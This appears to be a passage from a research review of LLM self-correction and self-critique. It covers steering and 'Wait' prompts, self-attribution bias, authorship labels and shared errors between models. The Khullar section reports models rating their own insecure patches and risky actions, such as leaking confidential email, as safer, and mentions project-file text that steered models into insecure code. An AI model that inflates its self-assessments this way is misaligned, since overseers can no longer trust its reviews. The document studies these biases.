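Subtracting a multiple of the conversational-role direction, $d$, from the activations moves the model towards the state it would be in if the user had made the error. The multiplier is the steering strength.

The following rates are for GSM8K-SC, the dataset from which Tsui had computed the direction:

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
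|---|---|---|
| Error in own turn, no steering | 1.9% | 19.0% |
| Steering, strength 3 | 25.8% | 31.4% |
| Steering, strength 5 | 31.4% | 60.8% |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 2.8% | 19.2% |
| Error in the user's message | 65.2% | 89.5% |

Steering restored a substantial share of the lost corrections, but not all. The same direction also helped on the other two datasets, except for Qwen on the trivial questions, where its blind spot was already small. Too much steering can reduce the gain. On the trivial questions, Llama's correction rate rose from 13.6% to 48.6% at strength 3 but fell to 27.3% at strength 5. At strength 5, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a user.

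If "Wait" worked by the same mechanism as steering, it should move the activations in the same direction. Tsui measured this movement on the same scale as the steering strength and got averages of 0.09 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen. Both are negligible, since even a strength of 1 raised Llama's corrections on GSM8K-SC by only 1.5 points. On PRM800K-SC, "Wait" raised Llama's corrections from 2.0% to 19.4%, more than steering did there at any strength.

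So "Wait" seems to work through a different mechanism. Tsui suggests that models learn during pretraining that "wait" often comes before a second look. The word also makes it unnatural to end the turn, so the model has to keep writing, and it is likely to write an objection next. A model may respond to the word without ever using it. According to Kou and colleagues, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B almost never writes "wait", yet the chat version corrects itself when someone else supplies the word. But the measurement covers only one layer of each model and doesn't identify this other mechanism.

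Chen, Su and colleagues argue that "Wait" is incidental and that the role label explains most of the effect. In their experiment, putting "Wait," before the copied claim in the user's message did not consistently improve results over the claim alone. But that claim was already outside the model's turn, and they didn't add the word to the model's own text, where Tsui found the large effect. The two results are compatible if a change of role and a prompt for doubt can each trigger a correction without the other.

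Every item in these benchmarks contains an error, so a method that makes a model doubt everything can only help its score. In practice, a developer would have to add "Wait" to correct answers as well, so the word would not indicate which answers are wrong. It does give some indication when a model writes it unprompted. Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-3's base version wrote "wait" soon after 47.1% of planted errors and 19.9% of correct steps.

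Some kinds of self-review also turn correct answers into wrong ones, though *Self-Correction Bench* doesn't measure how often "Wait" does this. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, five models without a reasoning mode reviewed their own answers, improving 233 and making 342 worse, for a net drop in accuracy of 2.1%. The drop was largest on easy questions, where most first answers were already right.

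### A theory of growing errors

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, a theoretical paper from July 2026, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance of the model's internal state that may grow or fade as the model writes. Let $h_t$ be the state at token $t$. The matrix $J_t = \partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$ describes how a small change in one state affects the next, and the product over a text of $T$ tokens is

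$$F_T = J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_1$$

The spectral radius $\rho$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $F_T$, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks certain directions. If $\rho$ is above 1, some disturbances grow when one applies $F_T$ repeatedly, and if it is below 1, they all eventually fade. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model has a blind spot exactly when $\rho \geq 1$. They also argue that a word like "Wait" triggers a correction exactly when

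$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

where $\kappa$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the word changes the state.

The theory assumes that each state equals the previous token's state plus an update, that the matrices $J_t$ have bounded size, and that $F_T$ has a single leading eigenvalue. The first assumption doesn't fit transformers, the networks behind these models. In a transformer, updates add up from layer to layer within one token, and information passes between tokens through attention. The theory also depends on a contrast between an error the model generates, which disturbs its state, and a user's error, which is fixed text. But in the experiment, Tsui inserted both errors as fixed text.

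The condition for "Wait" doesn't work either. If $\rho$ is above 1, the threshold is negative, so any word should trigger a correction. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous in this case. If $\rho$ is below 1, the first result implies that there is no blind spot to remove. Yet they reproduce the effect of "Wait" by setting $\rho$ to 0.95, a value at which their own theory rules out a blind spot. In their proof, they also derive that $\kappa$ must lie below the threshold, but then conclude the opposite.

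They report $\rho$ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots above 60% for two ordinary chat models, and values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots below 10% for two reasoning models. These four text models can't show that $\rho$ matters, because any other difference between ordinary and reasoning models would explain the results just as well. They report similar agreement for image and video generators, but again they only compare two sets of numbers and don't change $\rho$ to see whether the blind spot changes with it.

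The paper also credits reinforcement learning with bringing $\rho$ below 1, but one of the two reasoning models is a DeepSeek distillation, a kind of model that learns to reason through supervised fine-tuning. The numbers also conflict, since the four text models' individual blind spots average 36%, while the main comparison gives 64.5% for the same models. The paper therefore gives little reason to believe that growing disturbances cause the blind spot.

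### Errors the models made themselves

Planted errors are useful because the model often has the knowledge to correct them. In practice, the errors that matter are the ones the model made itself, and it may have made them because it lacked that knowledge. So developers can't use the 64.5% figure to estimate how often a deployed model will fail to correct itself.

Tsui collected answers that three small models got wrong in ProcessBench and RewardBench 2, and showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The rates are far lower than for planted errors, and this result is the most relevant to self-critique.

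| Model | Source of the errors | Number of errors | Corrected in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | ProcessBench, mathematics | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ProcessBench, mathematics | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ProcessBench, mathematics | 274 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench 2, facts | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2, facts | 130 | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2, mathematics | 138 | 4.3% |

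Altogether, the models corrected about 74 of 988 errors. The blind spot formula is uninformative here because the sample contains only errors that the models had left uncorrected. The correction rate for the model's own turn is therefore zero by selection, and the blind spot would be 1 even if a model corrected just one error in the user's message.

Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Correcting an error implies that the model had that knowledge, but a model that failed to correct one may have lacked it or may have needed a different prompt, such as a direct request to check a particular step. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

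Missing knowledge probably explains a good part of the remainder. When Tsui left out the two hardest sets of ProcessBench problems, the rates rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 57.6% of the errors in PRM800K-SC, which other models had made, but only 6.4% of its own in ProcessBench. The two groups of problems differ in difficulty and in how they were selected, because the ProcessBench group contains only problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed. If it failed them because it lacked the necessary knowledge, it will also lack that knowledge when it reviews its answers.

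The lower bound also has a weakness, because the researchers counted correct final answers, and a model that sees a problem again may solve it on the second attempt without noticing the error in the first. Some of the 74 corrections could be lucky retries. Ruling this out would require giving the model the problem again without the wrong answer and comparing the success rates.

Models can catch many more of their own errors when the question is easier or more direct. ChatGPT and GPT-4 recognized most of their false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about each one separately. Models caught about two thirds of their own errors in the code conversion test by Reddy and colleagues. Neither result is comparable with the rates in the table, because rejecting a claim is easier than producing the right answer.

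For the three small models, moving a mistake to the user's message fixes only a small part of the problem. If Llama-3.1-8B left 100 errors like those in ProcessBench, it would correct about ten after they were moved. Larger models may do better, but Tsui tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on their own errors.

The remedies may not carry over to natural errors either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small sudokus. One in five training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The researchers then tested the models on new planted errors and on errors that arose naturally in a model with the same starting point that had seen only correct solutions.

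On sudokus, the Qwen model recognized 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, it recognized 100% of the planted errors and corrected 99%, but recognized 78% of the natural ones and corrected 40%. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

The planted errors in multiplication were realistic, since the program that made them could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on context. A program plants an error at a random place, whereas a model makes one at a step where the wrong continuation is already likely. The texts in Tsui's fine-tuning experiment came from reasoning models, so they may have taught a more general habit of correction than these artificial corrections did. But Tsui tested the fine-tuning, the role direction and "Wait"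 only on planted errors, so the reductions of 76.0% and 89.3% could be much smaller for a model's own errors.

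## How conversation position and authorship labels change a model's ratings

When Tsui planted errors in models' text, many models overlooked them by ending their turn. A critic in a retry loop can't do that because it has to give a verdict, but its verdict can still depend on where the patch appears in the conversation and how the prompt describes its author. Khullar and colleagues measured both effects in ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, by keeping the patch or action the same and changing only how they presented it.

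### One patch in three places

The models rated each patch in three of the arrangements described earlier: in the same turn, in a later turn, and in a fresh session that didn't mention an author, which served as the baseline. For item $i$, the effect of position is

$$\Delta(i) = r_{\text{self}}(i) - r_{\text{base}}(i)$$

where $r_{\text{self}}$ is the rating when the item stands in the model's own turn and $r_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline rating. Self-attribution bias means that $\Delta$ is positive for ratings of correctness or negative for ratings of risk.

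To test ratings of correctness, the researchers had models fix real bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from open-source projects, and ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. They chose bugs that a weaker Llama model had failed to fix, to get many plausible but wrong patches. In another setting, the project files contained text that steered models towards insecure code, and the researchers kept only the patches where the steering had worked. In the other main settings, models used a computer, for example as an assistant that handled company email and could pass confidential information to outsiders.

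In all of these settings, models tended to rate their work more favourably when it appeared in their own turn, though not every model did so in every setting. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared in its own turn. In the email setting, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh session but 0 in its own conversation. Such reversals were rare, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction.

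The average shift in the computer-use settings may be too high because the researchers left out cases where the model denied having taken the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. Models that objected this strongly would probably also have rated the action as risky.

### Wrong patches gain the most

If a critic inflates every patch's rating by the same amount, say two points, the developer can easily correct for it by raising the passing mark by two points. Inflation is harmful when some patches gain more than others, because the ratings then become less reliable at separating good patches from bad ones.

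Khullar and colleagues measured this separation with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that fails, with ties counting as half. Random ratings have an AUROC of 0.5, and ratings that put every passing patch above every failing one have an AUROC of 1.

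When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh session, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in a previous turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, which narrowed the gap between the two groups.

A drop from 0.99 to 0.89 can have a large effect on a retry loop. Suppose the ratings of passing and failing patches follow two bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the passing mark so that the critic accepts a share $T$ of the correct patches. The false acceptance rate is then

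$$F = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(T) - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its centre. The following estimates use $T = 0.9$ and an author that is right 60% of the time, as in the earlier example of a retry loop.

| Where GPT-5 rates its patch | AUROC | False acceptance rate | Accepted patches that are correct |
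|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 0.99 | 2% | 98.4% |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 24% | 84.9% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 33% | 80.6% |

The estimates are rough, because real ratings are mostly whole numbers and don't follow neat curves, but they show why a critic that still orders 89% of pairs correctly can let through many times more errors.

The AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high. In an online discussion of Khullar and colleagues' results, a reader noted that average ratings in fresh sessions hardly differed between the models that wrote the patches, and that almost every judge rated GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. Judges that could order nearly every pair correctly should have favoured the stronger model, provided it fixed more of the bugs. The direction of the drop is therefore more trustworthy than its exact size. SWE-bench was the only main setting where the quality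 of the work could be checked with tests, so there are no comparable AUROC figures for risk ratings.

### Why the model must have written the patch

The researchers also gave each model patches that other models had written and presented them as its own. They compared each rating with the one the same model gave that patch in a fresh session. Ratings rose most when the model had actually written the patch, and the increase was often close to zero when another model had.

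This rules out a simple explanation based on wording. If the fresh-session prompt just sounded stricter than the follow-up question, it would lower the ratings of all patches. The role marker and the request were also the same for a model's own patches and for supplied ones, so the difference must come from the patch's text or from how well that text fits the conversation.

In fresh sessions without labels, models were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models' patches, so the bias seems to need both a position in the assistant's turn and text that the model would plausibly have written there. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognise their own answers. Familiarity could also produce the bias without recognition, because another model's patch would fit the conversation less well and make it easier to continue with an objection. The experiments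 don't distinguish between these explanations.

A multiple-choice test supports the idea that the model's own choice matters. Models rated every option, chose one, and then rated all of them again. The chosen option's rating rose, which a general tendency to give higher ratings the second time wouldn't explain.

Position still affected ratings of some kinds of supplied material. The researchers supplied the actions in the 200 computer-use scenarios, yet models often rated an action as less risky when it appeared as their own. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, gives the example of models that had to click a phishing link and then rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. With supplied essays, the direction of the effect varied by model. When the essays appeared as its own, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated their harmfulness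 0.74 points more favourably, but Gemma 3 27B rated it 2.42 points less favourably. Seven of the ten models became stricter on average, although the researchers describe self-favouring shifts as more common.

### Testing a critic on supplied examples

Developers usually test a critic on a fixed set of examples whose correct verdicts they already know. The set is easy to reuse and lets them compare critics. But if the deployed critic will rate its own work in the conversation where it produced that work, this test measures the critic in the setting where self-attribution bias is weakest.

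Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's patches had an AUROC of 0.99 even when the patches appeared in Claude's own turn. GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.89. A developer who saw only the 0.99 would reasonably conclude that follow-up questions are a safe way to review code. In the estimates above, if wrong patches gained higher ratings and correct ones kept theirs, a passing mark that lets through 2% of wrong patches in the test would let through about a third of wrong patches in use.

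The comparison changes both the judge and the origin of the patches, so Claude Sonnet 4 may simply be less prone to the bias than GPT-5. The results for all pairs of judge and author provide better evidence, and there the gains were concentrated in pairs where both were the same model. However, those results don't include AUROC figures, so they can't show how much a fixed test would overstate each model's accuracy.

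To get a realistic estimate, a developer would have to let the model write its own patches, test which are correct, and ask for ratings in the same conversation. It is simpler to move the patch to a fresh session, which removes the difference in position between test and deployment. Follow-up questions are still tempting because they are cheaper when the provider can reuse the computation stored for the conversation.

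Khullar and colleagues tested only short, simple tasks, usually with one action and one rating. In a long agent run, dozens of turns and several test results may separate a patch from its review, and the application may have replaced parts of the conversation with a summary. The bias could weaken as the patch gets further back in the conversation, or grow as later work builds on it. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

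### Labels on text without a writing style

Moving a patch into an assistant turn implies who wrote it. A prompt can also name the author directly. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tests this with the sets of ready-made story elements described earlier, which contain no model-written text. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the elements, making 30 selections each.

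First, every model judged all 300 selections three times without knowing who had made them. It gave scores from 1 to 7 for originality, for coherence, for how much the elements depended on one another, and for whether the story would be worth telling. The researchers then fitted the model

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{own} + u_{\text{judge}} + u_{\text{selector}} + u_{\text{selection}}$$

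where "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The $u$ terms allow for strict and lenient judges, for models that make better selections, and for differences between individual selections. The coefficient $\beta_S$ is what remains of self-preference after these adjustments.

With all ten judges, $\beta_S$ was +0.18 points. It dropped to +0.003 when the researchers left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything similar scores. A judge like this can appear to favour itself without doing so, because if other judges rate its selections poorly, it will still score them higher than the formula predicts. The guessing judges that Roytburg and colleagues identified created a similar false appearance of self-preference.

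Because leaving out two judges after seeing their scores might look selective, the researchers also analysed all ten and let the effect vary between them. The average effect was still 0.18, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44. The standard deviation across judges was 0.41, more than twice the average. The null result therefore applies to judges as a group, and individual judges may still favour or disfavour their own selections.

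For the label experiment, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one by that judge and one by another model. The judge then saw one selection at a time. The prompt described it either as "your own selection" or as the selection of "another language model", and half of these descriptions were false. The averages over 4,800 evaluations were:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
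|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points, and all ten judges scored higher under it. The true author made almost no difference. The label's effect was largest for how much the elements depended on one another (0.57) and for originality (0.53), and smallest for coherence (0.29).

Compared with the unlabelled scores, the label "your own selection" raised scores by an average of 0.15 points across the ten judges, and "another language model" lowered them by 0.28. About two thirds of the gap between the labels came from lower scores for work attributed to another model. Six judges showed both effects. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their scores for work labelled as their own but did not reliably lower them for work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's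 but did not reliably raise them for work labelled as its own. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written and another model had restyled. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.196 points on a 1-to-10 scale and its novelty score by 0.244, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.116. Neither experiment had correct ratings to compare against, so they can't show whether labels make a judge worse at telling good work from bad. If the labels shifted all scores equally, a developer could correct for them by moving the passing mark.

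### How the label studies compare

Khullar and colleagues reached the seemingly different conclusion that labels have a weak effect on ratings. In a fresh session, they showed models insecure patches and said that the model itself had written them, said that another model had, or gave no author. Each model's average ratings under these three conditions were typically within 0.5 points of each other on a 10-point scale. The researchers called this effect weak because ratings shifted considerably more when a model's own patch was placed in its own turn of the conversation.

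The two studies differ mostly in what they compare the label effect with. The 0.43-point effect for story elements is 7.2% of the range from 1 to 7, or 0.72 points on a 0-to-10 scale. That is larger than the differences Khullar and colleagues found, but of a similar order of magnitude. It stands out because the authorship of the selections had no other effect and because the experiment was large enough to measure a small shift precisely.

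In a related test for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had several Claude models grade the safety of an agent's behaviour in transcripts labelled in the prompt as coming from either Claude or another company's leading model. A small model that was not among the graders had produced all the transcripts, so a grader couldn't be responding to its own writing. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured the transcripts labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism, especially when the system message reminded it that it was Claude, and Sonnet 4.6 was in between.

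| Study | Material | Difference between labels | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | Insecure patches | Typically up to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 10 | Up to 5% |
| *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* | Story elements | 0.43 on a scale of 1 to 7 | 7.2% |
| *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* | Research proposals | 0.196 on a scale of 1 to 10 | 2.2% |
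| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Agent transcripts | Less than 0.2 out of 10 | Less than 2% |

The kind of material being rated may explain part of the variation. Judges have more freedom in scoring the originality of a story idea than the safety of an action, so a label can influence the originality score more.

When a label names a particular model, that model's reputation also affects the ratings. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the name "Claude" raised every judge's scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whoever had written the text. False names shifted the judges' choices of the best text by up to 50 percentage points, but their quality ratings by at most 12. A Claude judge would therefore appear to favour itself, and a Gemini judge to disfavour itself, even if each was only responding to the names as the other judges did. The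 neutral wording "another language model" avoids this problem.

In *The Quiet Bundling*, an experiment with two coding agents, even named labels had little effect on code grades. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 graded 25 Python snippets with randomly assigned authorship labels. Neither meaningfully favoured code labelled with its own company's name, and both gave slightly higher grades to code labelled as human-written.

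The same agents did favour themselves when choosing a critic. When asked to design an evaluation system, each nearly always named its own model as the judge if the prompt listed no alternatives. Claude Opus 4.6 chose itself in 92% of runs inside the Claude Code program even when the prompt recommended a competitor, but in only 7% of runs without that program's built-in instructions. A developer who lets an agent arrange its own review may therefore get self-critique without asking for it.

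### Labels that contradict the conversation

Khullar and colleagues varied the stated author only in fresh sessions, where nothing else suggested that the model had written the patch. A label may matter more if it contradicts the conversation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the open model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. In a second turn, the model received advice supposedly from another language model and gave a final answer. The researchers either left its first answer visible in the model's earlier turn or replaced it with "xx".

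Gemma changed its earlier answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the message contained no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer also made Gemma more confident, although it had learned nothing new. But when the prompt said the visible answer was from another language model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%).

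Telling a model that someone else wrote its earlier answer can apparently cancel an effect that the conversation would otherwise produce, even though telling it in a fresh session that it wrote the answer has little effect. Telling an agent that someone else wrote its patch might therefore reduce its bias without a fresh session. However, the evidence comes from models answering short factual questions a second time, which is a different task from rating code. The statement would also be false, and a model that recognises its own patch might not believe it.

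The experiment also matters for loops in which a separate critic sends its objections back to the author. When the advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, the model switched 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. An author that sees its earlier answer may therefore keep a wrong answer despite a justified correction. But even after Kumaran and colleagues allowed for the effect of seeing the answer, Gemma reduced its confidence by about twice as much as the stated reliability of the advice warranted, so an author can also abandon a correct answer when the critic objects.

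### Why more reasoning did not reliably help

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 did when it judged insecure code and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce self-attribution bias. By contrast, reasoning models largely lose the blind spot for errors in their own turn. Other reasoning models show similar biases. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed its answers less often when it could see them. The judges of the story elements worked at high reasoning effort where their interfaces offered that setting, and the labels still affected them, though the experiment did not test low effort for comparison.

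One likely reason is that the two failures occur at different stages. The correction blind spot involves errors that nobody asked the model to look for, so a habit of checking unprompted can remove much of it. In the rating experiments, the user has already asked for a check, so this habit adds less. The model instead errs in how severely it judges what it finds.

The results for supplied text fit this explanation. Tsui planted errors in the models' turns, and the models still left most of them uncorrected. Khullar and colleagues found that ratings of supplied patches hardly changed with position. If a single mechanism caused both failures, the planted errors should have been much easier to correct.

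The effect of reasoning probably also depends on the kind of question. Reasoning seems to help judges most when they can work out the right answer, but no calculation determines whether a patch's risk deserves a 4 or a 7. Khullar and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning only for judgments of harmfulness, so more reasoning might still help with judgments of correctness.

In some cases, the bias weakened with longer reasoning. Khullar and colleagues suspect that this happened because the interaction became less like a model judging output it had just produced. The later context omits the hidden reasoning that led to a patch, so the patch no longer follows from what the model can see and may look more like someone else's work. If so, longer reasoning would reduce the bias without making the critic more careful.

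Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, report a clearer benefit for the same model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 decisions in which one option was connected to itself, and it favoured that option less often when it reasoned more, with the largest drop between medium and high effort. The drop occurred because the model noticed the conflict of interest more often and declined to judge its own option, not because it started to choose the other options more evenly. A retry loop could respond to such a refusal by sending the patch to a different critic, although the refusal doesn't show whether the patch works. The model also has less reason to notice a conflict of interest when it is simply asked to rate the patch above than when it is one of the candidates in a choice.

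## Knowledge gaps that the author and the critic share

Moving an answer out of the assistant's turn, or changing its label, helps only if the model can then recognise the error, and often it can't. In an experiment in *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025), a model was asked who sings the theme song of the television series *Half & Half* and answered Erica Campbell. Judges without a search engine accepted this answer, although the singer was Melonie Daniels.

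Even an impartial judge will accept this answer if it has the same false belief as the author. "False belief" here means only that the model's weights make a false statement more likely than the true one in most contexts. A new session clears the conversation but uses the same weights, so the model will probably arrive at Erica Campbell again. This would help explain why the small models in Tsui's experiment corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own errors when those errors appeared in a user's message.

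A fresh session can still help if the first answer was an unlucky sample or if something in the conversation misled the model. The user can also give the new session facts that the author never had, but those would probably have helped in the old session too.

### Critics that solve the problem again

A critic with no reference answer may have to work out the answer for itself. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn this idea into a simple model. The critic solves the problem and accepts the author's answer if the two match. Let $c$ be the chance that the critic's own answer is right, and $q$ the chance that it makes the same mistake as the author when the author is wrong. The critic then accepts a share $c$ of correct answers and a share $q$ of wrong ones, which gives

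$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c - q)$$

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a critic might be right 60% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, $q$ is 0.13 and the AUROC is 0.73. If it picks the author's wrong option every time it errs, $q$ is 0.4 and the AUROC drops to 0.6, although its accuracy is still 60%. The extreme case in self-critique is a model that always gives the same answer to the same question. It would accept all of its own answers, right or wrong, so its verifier gain would be zero.

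Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet score answers from the smaller Claude Haiku. On research mathematics with five options per question, Sonnet itself solved only 26.7% of the problems, little more than the 20% expected from guessing. Its scores had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On factual questions, Sonnet solved 56.7%, and its scores had an AUROC of 0.74. Four open models showed the same contrast between the two subjects.

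The model doesn't account for easier ways of finding an error, such as noticing the wrong units or a faulty step in a proof. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict it to questions with one right answer and no outside evidence. Even on these questions, one of their five comparisons had an AUROC of 0.79, above the model's limit of 0.69. They suspect that differences in question difficulty inflated the figure.

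Some developers instruct the judge to answer the question before seeing the work. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this improves the verdicts on questions the judge answers correctly and worsens them on questions it gets wrong. A more capable model isn't always the better critic. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) describes a programming task on which Claude Opus 4.8 praised a boundary error that also occurred in its own solutions. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved the task in all three attempts, rarely gave a faulty program a high score.

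### The formula for false agreement

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana calculate how often two models accept the same false claim, which they call false agreement. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. For each model, let $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the standard deviation of its errors. Then

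$$\text{false agreement} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

The product $p_1 p_2$ is the overlap that would occur by chance if the errors were independent. A more accurate critic reduces this product. The rest of the formula is the overlap beyond chance, which shrinks if the critic tends to err on different claims from the author.

Suppose the author accepts 10% of false claims and the critic 5%. Then $s_1$ is 0.3 and $s_2$ is 0.218.

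| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Author's errors that the critic passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.69, the highest possible | 5% | 50% |

False agreement can't exceed 5%, because the critic accepts only 5% of false claims overall. In all three rows, the critic would have that same false acceptance rate if tested on a general collection of false claims. But the last column shows that correlation can make the rate up to ten times as high on the claims that the author gets wrong.

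If the critic is the same model and gives the same verdict on every claim, both error rates are 10% and the correlation is 1. The formula then gives a false agreement of 10%, so the critic passes all of the author's errors.

### Pairing models from different families

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement in 15 open models from five families, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. The five datasets covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a film review is positive. The researchers read each model's verdict from the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a claim is true. They compared families with two kinds of probe:

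| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Models from different families had less correlated errors, but they accepted almost as many of the same false claims. This is partly because correlation accounts for only about half of the false agreement in the formula, so even a sizeable drop in correlation lowers the total by about one percentage point. Two of the families also had only one model each, so these models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with the logistic probe was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. With the mass-mean probe, it was still 0.9 points lower for cross-family pairs,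 but this difference was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size.

Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more from testing a particular pair than from knowing which families the models belong to. Accuracy also made a clearer difference than family. When the researchers made each model's text verdicts accept as many claims as its mass-mean probe, false agreement was 13.3% for the text verdicts and 9.1% for the probes. Nearly all the improvement came from the product $p_1 p_2$, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%.

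These models judged fixed claims, not each other's work. Gorbett and colleagues point out that errors may be more correlated when a critic judges text that the author generated. A critic might also find the author's reasoning persuasive, and a bare claim includes no reasoning. The models also gave their verdicts without reasoning first. The comparison of families relies on probes, whereas a retry loop would normally use the critic's written verdict.

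Models that answer questions about images show a similar pattern. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 of them on the VQAv2 benchmark and found that their results on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.67 between models from the same family and 0.53 between models from different families. Both correlations are partly due to some questions being hard for every model.

### Checking a claim against its opposite

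Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that knowledge. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" with "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so two models that both accept both claims have made the same error. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower limit on false agreement.

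Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the check reveals these errors. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, and nobody can count these as shared errors without already knowing which claim is false.

After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say "yes", the check revealed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in text verdicts, depending on the dataset. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%.

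The check works best on models that contradict themselves, but a model with a firm false belief usually answers consistently. A model with the false belief that Erica Campbell sings the theme song would accept that claim and reject the claim that someone else does. If the author and critic share this belief, both will answer consistently and the check will find nothing. The check is therefore better at detecting careless approval than shared misconceptions. It also requires somebody to write the opposite of each claim, and its guarantee fails if both versions are true or both are false.

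### Shared wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests show more directly whether two models make the same mistake, because each question has several wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

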